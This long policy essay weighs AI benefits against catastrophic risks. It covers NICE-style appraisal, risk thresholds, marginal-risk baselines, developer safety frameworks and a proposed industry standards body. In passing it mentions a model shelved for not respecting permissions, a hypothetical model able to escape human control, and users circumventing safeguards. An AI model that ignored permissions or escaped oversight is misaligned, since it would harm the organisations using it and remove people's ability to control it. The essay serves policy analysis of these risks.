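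**The comparator is unclear.** Many AI tools rearrange work among staff instead of replacing one treatment with another. Researchers may test a triage tool against a rival algorithm or against decisions in old records, but the NHS needs to know how it compares with the nurses and doctors who triage patients now, with the staff and time they have. Even for drugs, which are easier to compare than reorganised clinics, missing or unsuitable comparisons explain most of the German verdicts of "no proven benefit" that IQWiG counted.

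Some clinicians also use general-purpose chatbots without their employer's approval, so usual care may already include AI by the time NICE appraises a tool. A hospital may then in practice be choosing between supervised and unsupervised use, and comparing the tool with care that involves no AI would not address that choice.

**An accurate model may bring no benefit.** Raman and colleagues showed that people can do badly with a model that does well on its own. Hill and colleagues add that even a tool people use well may not help patients. Suppose the assistant saves a doctor five minutes of writing per consultation, but the doctor spends two minutes checking its work. Over 20 consultations a day, the doctor saves an hour. If the clinic uses the hour to see four more patients, waiting times fall. If the doctor goes home earlier, the benefit goes mainly to the doctor, though the hospital may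 gain too if fewer doctors resign. If the hour is scattered across the day in three-minute gaps, there may be no measurable gain.

A developer that claims a benefit to patients would have to provide evidence for every link in this chain and account for drawbacks elsewhere. For example, a tool that detects more possible disease sends more people for tests, and many of them will turn out to be healthy.

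Hill and colleagues had little direct evidence. Of the 37 documents they reviewed, 17 were guidance, policy or assessment frameworks, and two were early studies that had not been peer reviewed. Their list of problems is convincing because NICE has met most of them before, in screening programmes and reorganised services. How often each problem will spoil an appraisal of frontier AI is still mostly a matter of judgement.

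### Tying a recommendation to a version and a use

The main remedy that Hill and colleagues propose is to limit each recommendation to a stated version, set-up and use of a tool. The recommendation would then say nothing about the supplier's other versions, or about the same version in a different job. They rate how easily NICE could adopt each of their proposals, and these are the most relevant ones:

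| Proposal | How feasible they think it is |
|---|---|
| Justify the choice of comparator at the start of the appraisal | High; NICE already does much of this |
| Count the costs of monitoring, updates and wider use over the tool's life | High |
| Tie guidance to a version, set-up and use, and list the changes that trigger a review | Moderate; needs a pilot |
| Recommend a tool conditionally while the NHS collects evidence | Moderate |
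| Require a detailed description of everything that makes up the tool | Lower; suppliers do not yet provide this consistently |
| Require a plan for how the supplier will test and report changes | Lower; NICE would need new ways to track updates |

The ratings show a weakness in the plan. NICE can't tie its guidance to a particular set-up without a detailed description of it, and Hill and colleagues think this description will be among the hardest things to get. They acknowledge that many of their other proposals depend on it. The equivalent for a medicine is knowing what is in the tablet, which NICE doesn't have to check because the regulator does so as part of licensing.

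Their review triggers are more practical. NICE would reassess a tool if it took on a new purpose, served different patients, gained more freedom to act or lost a safeguard, or if problems appeared in use. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that flags high-risk patients for a doctor to review, and later lets it book appointments without a doctor's involvement. The evidence about flagging patients would not cover booking appointments, even if the software had not changed.

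A change in the software is harder to detect if the tool's use stays the same. To address this, Hill and colleagues borrow an idea from the FDA, which lets makers of AI medical devices file a change plan in advance. The maker states which changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what standard the device must still meet. These plans work best for foreseeable changes, such as retraining on newer scans, but the developer of a general-purpose model often does not know what its next version will be able to do.

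Appraising each use could also create too much work. If a regulator had approved 20 uses of one model and the developer updated it every month, the question of whether the old evidence still applied would arise 240 times a year. Triggers and change plans would reduce the number of full reviews, but somebody would still have to check whether each update met a trigger. Doing this for thousands of uses would overwhelm a regulator, so a rule based on uses has to concentrate on the ones where mistakes matter most.

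### Current practice as the comparator

The Tony Blair Institute's *The Risk of Standing Still* (2026) suggests a simpler method for health systems. The institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, would judge each use of AI by how much benefit and how much risk it adds compared with current practice.

Like critics of the FDA, the institute thinks governments neglect the harm done by waiting. It points out that the realistic alternative is often no care at all. Kenya has about 240 radiologists for more than 56 million people, and would need over 5,000 to match the average in rich countries. The alternative to software that reads X-rays might be a specialist in London but nobody in rural Kenya. The software could be worse than the specialist and still save lives in Kenya, so a single verdict on it would be wrong in one of the two places.

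However, current practice is only one of the alternatives. If the Kenyan government can afford the software, it could instead spend the money on training radiologists or on something else entirely, and the institute's two measures would not show which option was best. The institute also describes its scores as illustrative judgements. It gives no threshold for how much extra risk a given improvement would justify, so two officials could agree on the scores and reach opposite decisions.

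The US government's rules include a comparison with current practice, but only for its own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run, has issued two memoranda on the subject. Friedler (2026) describes both as binding guidance.

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, covered AI that could affect people's rights or safety. An agency had to state the benefit it expected, in numbers if possible. Only an agency that could not give numbers explicitly had to explain why AI suited the task better than "alternative strategies". In every case, an agency was not supposed to use the AI if its benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" its risks.

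In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced this memorandum with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which requires a broader comparison but with weaker consequences. Before an agency deploys AI for a "high-impact" use, it has to assess the expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes" and consider the effects of not using AI. It also has to plan for a new assessment after any significant modification, which can include a change to the tool's purpose or its software. But the AI does not have to come out ahead, and the required practices no longer include stopping if the benefits fail to outweigh the risks.

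So federal agencies have to compare some uses of AI with the alternatives, but neither memorandum made outperforming them a general condition of use. The agencies also judge their own projects. Under M-25-21, the independent reviewer works for the agency and only has to be someone who did not help develop the tool. The agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements, and small pilots are exempt.

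An agency can also avoid the assessment by deciding that a use is not high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, said that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OMB's definition of high-impact covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision, so an agency can argue that a tool only advises the recruiter. If the recruiter nearly always takes the advice, that distinction makes no difference to the applicant. Any system that appraises uses needs a rule for deciding which uses to appraise, and the people applying that rule will often be the ones who want to use the AI.

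### Dangers that come with every use

All these methods take the viewpoint of an organisation that wants to use AI for a legitimate purpose. Somebody who wants to use AI to break into a power company will not ask a regulator to approve that use.

A model that can find flaws in software keeps that ability when a hospital uses it to write letters. The developer or the hospital can add safeguards that block dangerous requests, but a user who gets around them, or a thief who copies the model, can use it for anything it can do. An assessor who looked only at the letters might correctly find that they were accurate and saved time, without learning anything about this danger.

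Hill and colleagues advise NICE to rely on other bodies for judgements about cybersecurity and product safety, and to check only that the necessary approvals are in place. This is sensible for a health service, but it works only if another body has examined the underlying model.

A model that does not follow its instructions is also a problem for everyone who uses it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it did not respect permissions well enough. Releasing it could have brought that fault to hospitals, banks and power companies on the same day. Appraising each use separately would treat the risks to these organisations as unrelated, even though one flaw could cause failures in all of them at once.

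Testing the model as a whole also makes rare faults easier to find. Hill and colleagues describe a study of AI agents that took patients' histories and proposed diagnoses and treatments in 500 virtual urgent-care visits. Suppose a model has a dangerous fault that appears once in 10,000 cases. The chance of seeing it at least once in a study of that size is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

A pool of 100,000 cases from many different uses should contain about ten instances of the fault. Pooling works only if the fault appears in similar ways across those uses, which may not be true of a customised model. But that assumption is reasonable for a tendency the model picked up in training, and no single hospital could collect enough cases to check.

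A defender of appraising uses can rightly reply that even these dangers depend on how people get access to the model. An attacker can do much less with a note-writing tool that only hospital staff can open than with a model that anyone can download and retrain. Carpenter and Ezell raise a related worry, that a regulator may struggle to identify an AI product when customers can keep changing it. Even so, a regulator should judge severe risks for the whole release (the model, its safeguards and the access people will have to it) rather than one use at a time.

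### One model with three uses

An invented example shows how a model could pass every appraisal of its uses and still do more harm than good. A developer wants to offer a new model to the public. Assessors study three uses and compare each with what people do now, which in some cases means using the developer's older model. They estimate the following amounts for the first year:

| Use | Added benefit | Added harm from mistakes in that use | Net benefit |
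|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting hospital notes | $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Repairing software | $6 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| Tutoring students | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| **Total** | **$11 billion** | **$4 billion** | **$7 billion** |

All three uses pass. But suppose that releasing the model to the public also raises the chance of a $100 trillion pandemic by 1 in 10,000 that year, because somebody might use it to design a virus. If benefits and catastrophes can go on one scale, the expected loss is

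$100 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $10 billion

Subtracting this from the $7 billion leaves a net loss of $3 billion, so the release fails.

None of the assessors has made a mistake. Even if the one who studied hospital notes had considered pandemic risk, they would have been right to conclude that note-writing adds almost nothing to it. The risk comes from making the model available to everyone, and would be about the same if no hospital ever used it. This risk is like the rent on a department store. Every department can earn more than it spends on stock and staff, and the store can still go bankrupt if their combined surplus doesn't cover the rent.

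A regulator that counted the whole $10 billion against each use would make the opposite mistake. Suppose the three uses had net benefits of $6 billion, $5 billion and $4 billion. Each would fail on its own, although their combined benefit of $15 billion would exceed the shared risk of $10 billion. The regulator has to count the shared risk once, against the combined benefits of all the uses.

The appraisals of individual uses would still help, because they could suggest a better way to release the model. Say the developer offers it only to hospitals and software companies, under contract and with checks on who is using it. The public loses the tutoring, worth $1 billion. If the restrictions also cut the added risk of a pandemic to 1 in 100,000, the expected loss falls to $1 billion, and the limited release has a net benefit of

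$2 billion + $4 billion − $1 billion = $5 billion

A regulator that judged only the model might have banned it altogether, and one that judged only the uses would have allowed the full release.

Real figures would be much less certain. The three uses leave out everything else people might do with the model, so the true benefit could be far larger than $7 billion. The estimate of the pandemic risk is even less reliable. If the full release added a risk of 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be $5 billion and the release would pass. Somebody who thinks no benefit can justify such a risk would set a fixed limit instead of weighing benefits against losses, but that limit would also have to apply to the release as a whole, since no single use would ever exceed it.

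The example also suggests which changes should lead to which kind of review. If the developer sells the limited version to hospitals for a new purpose, such as sorting urgent cases, the assessors need to study that use, but the risk of a pandemic has hardly changed. If the developer replaces the model with a more capable one, the regulator has to estimate that risk again, even if the hospital notes look the same.

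## Whether AI's benefits and severe risks can be weighed together

Under the rule used so far, a release is worthwhile if its added benefit exceeds the added probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the loss. To apply that rule, a regulator has to measure the benefit and the loss in the same unit. Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) are a reasonable choice, despite the objections to them, because severe AI risks are mostly risks to people's lives.

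### The break-even probability

Suppose a new model would add 10,000 QALYs a year compared with existing models, mostly by helping doctors to diagnose diseases sooner. Suppose also that it could help somebody start a pandemic that killed a million people, each of whom would otherwise have had 30 more QALYs. The loss would be 30 million QALYs. The benefit outweighs the risk as long as the model raises the yearly probability of that pandemic by less than

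10,000 ÷ 30,000,000 = 1 in 3,000

| Added probability per year | Expected loss (QALYs) | Net result (QALYs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300 | +9,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,000 | +7,000 |
| 1 in 3,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 300,000 | −290,000 |

The benefit is the same in every row. If the assessor had misjudged it by a factor of two, the break-even point would move only to 1 in 1,500 or 1 in 6,000, whereas the probabilities in the table differ by a factor of 1,000. Better hospital trials would therefore do little to show whether the benefit outweighs the risk until somebody had narrowed the range of risk estimates.

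A regulator also cannot safely rely on the most likely estimate. Suppose it is 96% sure that the added probability is 1 in 100,000, but thinks there is a 4% chance that it is 1 in 100. The weighted average is about 1 in 2,400, so the model fails. Because a small doubt can decide the result, anyone who can make a high estimate sound plausible has a lot of influence.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive, the same benefit would justify raising its probability by only about 1 in 24 million, even without counting future generations.

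### What trials of AI models have measured

Most trials of AI at work compare people who have an AI tool with people who don't. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) also tried to measure what a better model adds. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks typical of their professions, such as evaluating a supplier's contract. Merali randomly assigned them to use one of 13 models or to work without AI. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if experienced professionals graded it at least 5 out of 7.

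People with a model earned $1.79 a minute, compared with $0.73 for people without one. About half of the gain came from speed and half from better grades.

A year of progress in the models made much less difference. People finished about 8% faster for each year newer the model was, which saves two minutes on a 25-minute task. As developers used more computing power, the models' unaided work improved, but the work people produced with them did not improve. Merali attributes this to people stopping once a result is good enough.

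Someone who takes 8% less time than with last year's model can do about 9% more work in an hour. Compared with having no AI, the gain in speed alone raised basic earnings per minute by 81%. A developer that compared its new model with no AI could therefore report about nine times the benefit it would find against last year's model.

Even the 8% figure is uncertain. It was only just statistically significant, and Merali's analysis places people without AI at the start of the timeline, in November 2022, so some of the apparent progress may come from having any model at all rather than a newer one. The figure could also be too low, because participants could exchange only text with the models. The gain on tasks that required several steps with other software was small and could have been due to chance, and newer models may have improved most at those tasks.

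Research on programmers also leaves the benefit of newer models unclear. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined studies published from 2022 to 2025 and found that the estimated gain did not grow as models improved. But each estimate was a running average of all the studies up to that point, so a recent improvement would show up slowly.

*From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes an experiment by Schwarcz and colleagues in which AI tools raised the quality of professional work per minute by 34% to 140%. Quality improved more than in earlier studies of models such as GPT-4, which suggests newer models help more, though differences between the studies could explain part of the gap. The paper also cites three randomised trials with 4,867 software engineers, in which those with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, completed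 26% more accepted code changes. However, these trials only compared using Copilot with not using it.

Merali estimates that continued progress in AI models could raise productivity across the American economy by about 20% over a decade if the models stay cheap to run. No developer could claim that gain for one release. If it came from 200 releases, each would raise productivity by about 0.1% on average.

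An assessor would still have to convert productivity gains into QALYs. Suppose a model saves British companies £150 million a year. At the health department's £15,000 per QALY, the saving is worth 10,000 QALYs. At the Treasury's £70,000, it is worth about 2,100. The break-even probability then falls from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 14,000. The Treasury's figure fits this case better, because private companies' savings don't go to the NHS.

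### Estimating the probability

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found little research quantifying the risks of frontier models. Developers who do quantify these risks often ask experts for estimates, according to a June 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

Some figures in the policy literature are only illustrations, though they look like estimates of the risk from real models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that raises the chance of somebody acquiring a biological weapon by 0.01%. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model with a 1% chance of escaping human control.

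Analysts can try to improve their estimates by dividing a catastrophe into steps. For a biological attack, the steps might be having the idea, obtaining the organism, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. Koessler and colleagues suggest assigning the steps to different assessors, which makes it harder for a company to produce the overall estimate it wants.

Small errors at each step can add up to a very large one. Suppose one group a year attempts an attack and would certainly fail without the model. With the model, it has a 10% chance of completing each of the five steps, given that it has completed the ones before. Its chance of completing all five is

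0.1⁵ = 1 in 100,000

and the model in the example passes easily. If the chance at each step is really 30%, the total is about 1 in 400, and the model fails badly. Assessors who are wrong by a factor of three at every step will be wrong by a factor of 243 overall. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out, but assessors who share a mistaken belief about terrorists will tend to make the same error.

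Koessler and colleagues point out that the necessary information is also divided. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about who might attack and where society is vulnerable.

Some risks are easier to estimate than others. In *Risk Tiers*, a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) are fairly optimistic about estimating the risk of cyberattacks. Organisations already report many attacks, and AI models will probably be able to break into poorly defended systems before well-defended ones, so smaller attacks should give some warning of larger ones. Ziosi and colleagues report that researchers have already applied step-by-step estimation to nine types of cyber risk. The risk of losing control of an AI system is much harder to estimate because there is no relevant history.

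Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to such uncertain decisions. One alternative they describe is robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. Instead of settling on one probability, planners test each option against many possible futures. Suppose the developer in the example could also offer a restricted release, with checks on who uses the model, that kept 7,000 of the 10,000 QALYs and removed nine-tenths of the added risk:

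| Risk added by a full release | Full release | Restricted release | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | +9,700 | +6,970 | 0 |
| 1 in 3,000 | 0 | +6,000 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | −290,000 | −23,000 | 0 |

The restricted release gives up about 2,700 QALYs if the risk is low and avoids most of the loss if it is high. A regulator could reasonably prefer it without knowing which row is right. But it still does net harm in the last row, so someone has to decide how seriously to take that possibility. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that methods like this are largely untested on frontier AI.

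### Setting a limit in advance

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London, take the idea from other industries. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a plane from flying on and landing safely should be no more than one in a billion per hour of flight. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those figures, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the safety gained.

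Since estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to choose what to test for. Their method has three steps:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Work out which abilities would take a model past that limit, given its safeguards and the people who might misuse it. These are called capability thresholds.
3. Test models for those abilities, and require stronger safeguards for any model that has them.

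For example, a regulator might accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a deadly pandemic. Analysts might conclude that a model would exceed this if it could guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus. Testers would then look for that ability, which is far easier to detect than such a small chance of a pandemic. The result would still be uncertain, because the analysts had to estimate how much risk the ability would create. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without dictating them. Exceeding a threshold might, for instance, require a company to notify its regulator or run deeper tests.

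Under the scheme proposed by Koessler and colleagues, benefits count when the risk limit is set, so a more valuable technology gets a looser limit. In other industries, the usual advice is that benefits cannot justify exceeding the unacceptable level of risk. But the scheme would let a company keep a capability threshold that seemed too loose if the capabilities in question brought substantial benefits, and a company under commercial pressure could easily abuse that exception.

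Other industries have no agreed figure for acceptable risk that could be applied to AI. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

Some regulators also treat one large accident as much worse than many small ones that kill the same total number of people. The Dutch nuclear rule allows a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills ten people, but only 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000. The larger accident kills 100 times as many people but has to be 10,000 times less likely. The break-even calculation, which multiplies probability by loss, would require it to be only 100 times less likely. Extended to a million deaths, the Dutch formula would allow a yearly chance of 1 in a quadrillion, which no AI developer could demonstrate.

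Few regulators have set their limits by systematically comparing costs and benefits. Maritime regulators came close by taking aviation as a model of acceptable safety, using airlines' revenue to estimate aviation's benefits, and working out how much benefit society should get for each expected death. Revenue would understate the benefits of AI.

The experts at the Oxford meeting faced the same difficulty. Caputo and colleagues report that benefits should count, since refusing to deploy a model means forgoing them, but that nobody can yet measure them well enough to compare them with the risks. It is hard to estimate how likely a particular model is to help cure cancer, or to say how much economic growth would make up for the deaths in a terrorist attack. Until measurement improves, they want standards to focus on harm.

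That is sensible advice for a company writing its first safety policy, but a regulator that ignored benefits would treat a model that speeds up drug research the same as a copy of a rival's chatbot. Merali's trial shows that researchers can measure some everyday benefits, at least roughly. A regulator could use such evidence to recognise a model that adds almost nothing, even if it could not estimate the value of one that might transform medicine.

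### A baseline that keeps rising

Companies often find it easier to estimate a model's marginal risk than its total risk. Williams and colleagues, also at GovAI, list four possible baselines for marginal risk: what people can do on their own, the world at some earlier date, the company's previous model, and a competitor's model. They consider marginal risk a sensible idea in general but worry about using a competitor's model as the baseline.

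In October 2025, the safety policies of at least six companies referred to this kind of comparison, some only by implication. Anthropic said in its policy that it might weaken its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI's policy allowed this only if the overall risk did not meaningfully increase, and OpenAI promised to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

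The reasoning is that one model's safeguards protect nobody if a similar model without them is available. Williams and colleagues give several reasons why this reasoning may fail. A company can't easily find out how good a rival's safeguards are. A terrorist may not know that the rival's model is more useful, or may find it hard to switch. Two models together may also be more dangerous than either alone. Accidents, such as harmful medical advice, become more common as more people use poorly protected models.

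They compare the problem to the case of a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal disease. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that protecting the worker would have made no difference, because exposure at the other four was enough to cause the disease. Some courts would still hold all five operators responsible.

Measuring against competitors can also let the total risk rise without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe from AI starts at 1 in 100,000, and every company considers it acceptable to raise the current level by 20%:

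| | Risk added by this release | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before any release | – | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1st release | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 83,000 |
| 10th release | 1 in 97,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 20th release | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 2,600 |

The twentieth company adds about 32 times as much risk as the first, even though both followed the same rule. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating marginal risk in absolute terms for a similar reason: a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

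A comparative benefit test would help here. If the catastrophe still means a loss of 30 million QALYs, a release that is nearly a copy of the one before and adds only 100 QALYs a year can justify an added risk of up to 1 in 300,000. If every release were like this, the first three would pass and the fourth would fail. But if every release brought a real gain of 10,000 QALYs, all 20 would pass, and the total risk would still reach 1 in 2,600. To prevent this, a regulator would need to limit the total risk.

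It would also need a fixed date from which to measure the total. The Frontier Model Forum warns that holding companies to a fixed standard could put careful ones at a disadvantage if others continue with weaker safeguards. A regulator could avoid some of this problem by applying the same limit to everyone and using two baselines. It would compare a new model with those already in use to see what the release adds, and with the world in, say, 2023 to see how far the total has risen.

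### How Meta treats benefits

Meta gives more attention to benefits than most developers do. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, has a section on assessing benefits and argues that the potential benefits to society are the reason to develop advanced AI. Meta says that considering benefits alongside risks helps it choose safeguards that don't destroy the model's value. But the framework sets out no method for measuring benefits or comparing them with risks. Meta notes that people can disagree about how much even a gain in productivity or revenue matters to society.

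In practice, the framework limits risk more than it weighs risks against benefits. Meta rates each model's risk of contributing to a catastrophe as critical, high, or "moderate or lower". It may deploy a critical or high-risk model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", and the framework contains no exception for especially useful models. Benefits can still affect how Meta reduces the risk. For a model that is very good at finding software flaws, for example, Meta promises to study whether attackers or defenders would gain more, and to consider giving access to defenders such as major software companies.

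Meta's 2026 version covers more models than the previous one but restricts them less. Meta used to ask mainly whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and now asks whether it would "substantially contribute" to one. The previous version required Meta to stop developing critical models, but the new one lets development continue with safeguards.

Meta has also partly guarded against a rising baseline. A danger belongs on its list if nobody could currently bring it about without general-purpose AI, so a rival's reckless release can't take a danger off the list. However, when Meta tests how much its model helps people with a dangerous task, the comparison group may use existing AI models. A dangerous rival model would make that group more capable, so Meta's model would seem to add less.

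Meta's framework does not give a probability of catastrophe for any of its three ratings. In an example of its standards for biological weapons, Meta would require safe answers to at least 80% of the questions in one test, and to 40% when testers used typical tricks to get round the safeguards. Estimating the risk from those percentages would also require knowing how many people are trying to build a weapon and what they could do with the unsafe answers. Meta also sets the limits, assesses its own models and decides whether to release them.

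### A ceiling, with comparison below it

A regulator could combine a fixed limit on risk with a comparison of benefits and harms. Suppose the law caps the yearly chance of a pandemic like the one in the example, from all AI models together, at 1 in 10,000. The regulator could then allow any release that adds less than 1 in a million to that chance, without requiring its developer to prove any benefit, as long as the total stays under the cap. Any other release would have to keep the total under the cap and add more benefit than expected harm.

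This arrangement requires less precision than a single sum. A release that uses up the whole cap has an expected loss of 3,000 QALYs a year. A model that adds 10,000 QALYs is therefore worth releasing at any level of risk below the cap, so the regulator doesn't need to know its exact risk. The comparison mainly rules out models that add very little benefit. It also lets the regulator favour the most beneficial models when total risk approaches the cap.

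Under the ceiling, the regulator would have to refuse a model that added 10,000 QALYs and a 1 in 5,000 chance of the pandemic, even though its expected net benefit would be 4,000 QALYs. People who trust the estimates will think this wastes lives, while those who think the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, or that no benefit can justify such a risk, will see refusing such models as the purpose of the rule.

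The regulator would still have to show that the total risk was below the cap. Caputo and colleagues recommend a safety margin that grows with the uncertainty and the severity of the harm. If assessors could be wrong by a factor of 243, as in the five-step example, they would need an estimate below about 1 in 2.4 million to be confident that the true risk was under 1 in 10,000. Very few powerful models could meet that standard on estimates alone. The rule would work best where testers can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, or that it gives people no more help than existing models do. Nobody knows which tests would be reassuring enough about the risk of losing control of an AI system, so the regulator would have to rely largely on judgement for that risk.

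Lawmakers would also have to choose between one ceiling for all severe risks and a separate ceiling for each. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle from other industries that allows a new risk if the company has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. Under a single ceiling, a model that prevented many cyberattacks by repairing software could get approval despite making a pandemic more likely. That trade is hard to defend when the reduction in cyberattacks is fairly easy to measure and the estimate of pandemic risk is close to a guess. Separate ceilings would rule out that trade, though they might also block a model that made the world safer overall.

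### Who gains and who bears the risk

A total can also hide the fact that the people who benefit are not the people at risk. Suppose the model adds 10,000 QALYs, all of them to its users, and a pandemic risk of 1 in 10,000 that falls equally on everyone. If users make up a fifth of the population, the result is:

| | Benefit (QALYs) | Expected loss (QALYs) | Net result (QALYs) |
|---|---|---|---|
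| Users | 10,000 | 600 | +9,400 |
| Everyone else | 0 | 2,400 | −2,400 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **3,000** | **+7,000** |

The total would be the same if the benefits were spread across everyone, but many people would consider that release much fairer. NICE's decisions also leave some patients better off and others worse off, but they all belong to the same health service, and those who lose out may need an expensive drug themselves one day. A farmer in a country where nobody can afford the model has no similar chance of benefiting later.

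Safety regulators already pay some attention to who bears a risk. Koessler and colleagues note that many of them set one limit for the risk to any individual and another for accidents that kill many people at once. American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

An appraisal of an AI model could likewise report the result for each group as well as the total. Giving every group a veto would not work, because almost any technology leaves somebody slightly worse off, and opponents of a model could use the veto to block it for everyone. A more practical rule would require a stronger justification when a release leaves people who don't use the model worse off. The developer could meet this requirement by changing how the benefits and risks are distributed, such as by giving clinics in poorer countries free access or paying for disease surveillance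 before the release. In the example, measures that brought at least 2,400 QALYs a year to people outside the user group would offset their expected loss. Those people would still face a small risk of disaster that they had not agreed to, and some of them would refuse that risk whatever compensation they were offered.

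## What would give an appraisal force

*Assessment of Coverage in England of Cancer Drugs* notes that the NHS does not routinely provide drugs that NICE has not recommended. NICE can therefore keep a medicine from most patients in England without banning its sale. Because the NHS is by far the country's largest buyer of medicines, a company that NICE turns down has a good reason to run another trial or cut its price.

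No buyer has that position in AI. Most of AI's more than a billion users have a free account, pay for it themselves or rely on their employer's subscription. A developer that one government turned away could keep selling the same model everywhere else. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), nobody can recall the copies. It may also have used the model in its own research for months before any customer could refuse it. An AI appraiser would therefore need some other way to make developers produce evidence and accept its verdict.

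### Four sources of force

| Source of force | What it can stop | What evidence it can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Legal condition of release | Any release in the country, and internal use if the law covers it | Anything the law specifies, including benefit, before release |
| Public procurement | Sales to public bodies | Evidence about the uses a public body has in mind |
| Liability and insurance | Nothing directly, unless the law makes insurance compulsory | Company records after harm; an insurer's tests beforehand |
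| Standards body that firms must join | Releases by members | Access to members' models, under the body's rules |

A legal condition of release is the strongest of these. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a model from its first day. Such an agency could do little about a model run from abroad, though few developers would want to give up the American market.

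Procurement is closest to what NICE does. A ministry can refuse to buy a model until the developer shows it beats the current way of working, and American agencies already have to make that comparison for some of their own projects. But a developer that loses the contract keeps its other customers. Governments also want the best models for defence, so a threat to refuse every model would not be very believable.

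One problem with liability, as Dean Ball conceded, is that a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the developer. Even for smaller harms, Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks how a court would separate a fault in the model from a mistake by the company that built a product on it. Compulsory insurance would give insurers a reason to test the model beforehand, but Lorica doubts that they could price risks with so little history.

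Insurers also limit what they will pay. Suppose a model adds a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of the $100 trillion pandemic, and insurers will cover at most $10 billion. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, but the insurers' share is only $1 million, so the premium would hardly affect the developer's decision. Insurers also have no reason to consider how much good a model does, so they would readily cover a useless model if it were harmless.

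A standards body can be powerful if the law backs it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American brokerage firms, which fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. A firm that sells securities to the public generally has to belong, so expulsion puts it out of business. Most proposals for regulating frontier AI that attracted attention in the second half of 2026 started from this model.

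### A FINRA for AI

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026. The new body would set thresholds on a group of benchmarks, and any model that passed them would count as "Frontier-class", whether American or foreign, open or closed. Less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community.

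At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, the same period as in President Trump's executive order. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats, deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Hassabis expects AI to speed up drug discovery and help find new sources of clean energy, but no developer would have to show that its model did either.

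Within days, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to vet models, which the SEC would oversee (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, Claims Journal, 2026). The SEC seems an odd choice to oversee a body that tests whether a model can help make a biological weapon, but Fortune (2026) pointed out that no other federal agency has clear legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulator. Any other overseer would probably need a new law.

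The plan then lost its government part. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, says that a draft executive order stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected in public, and that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*).

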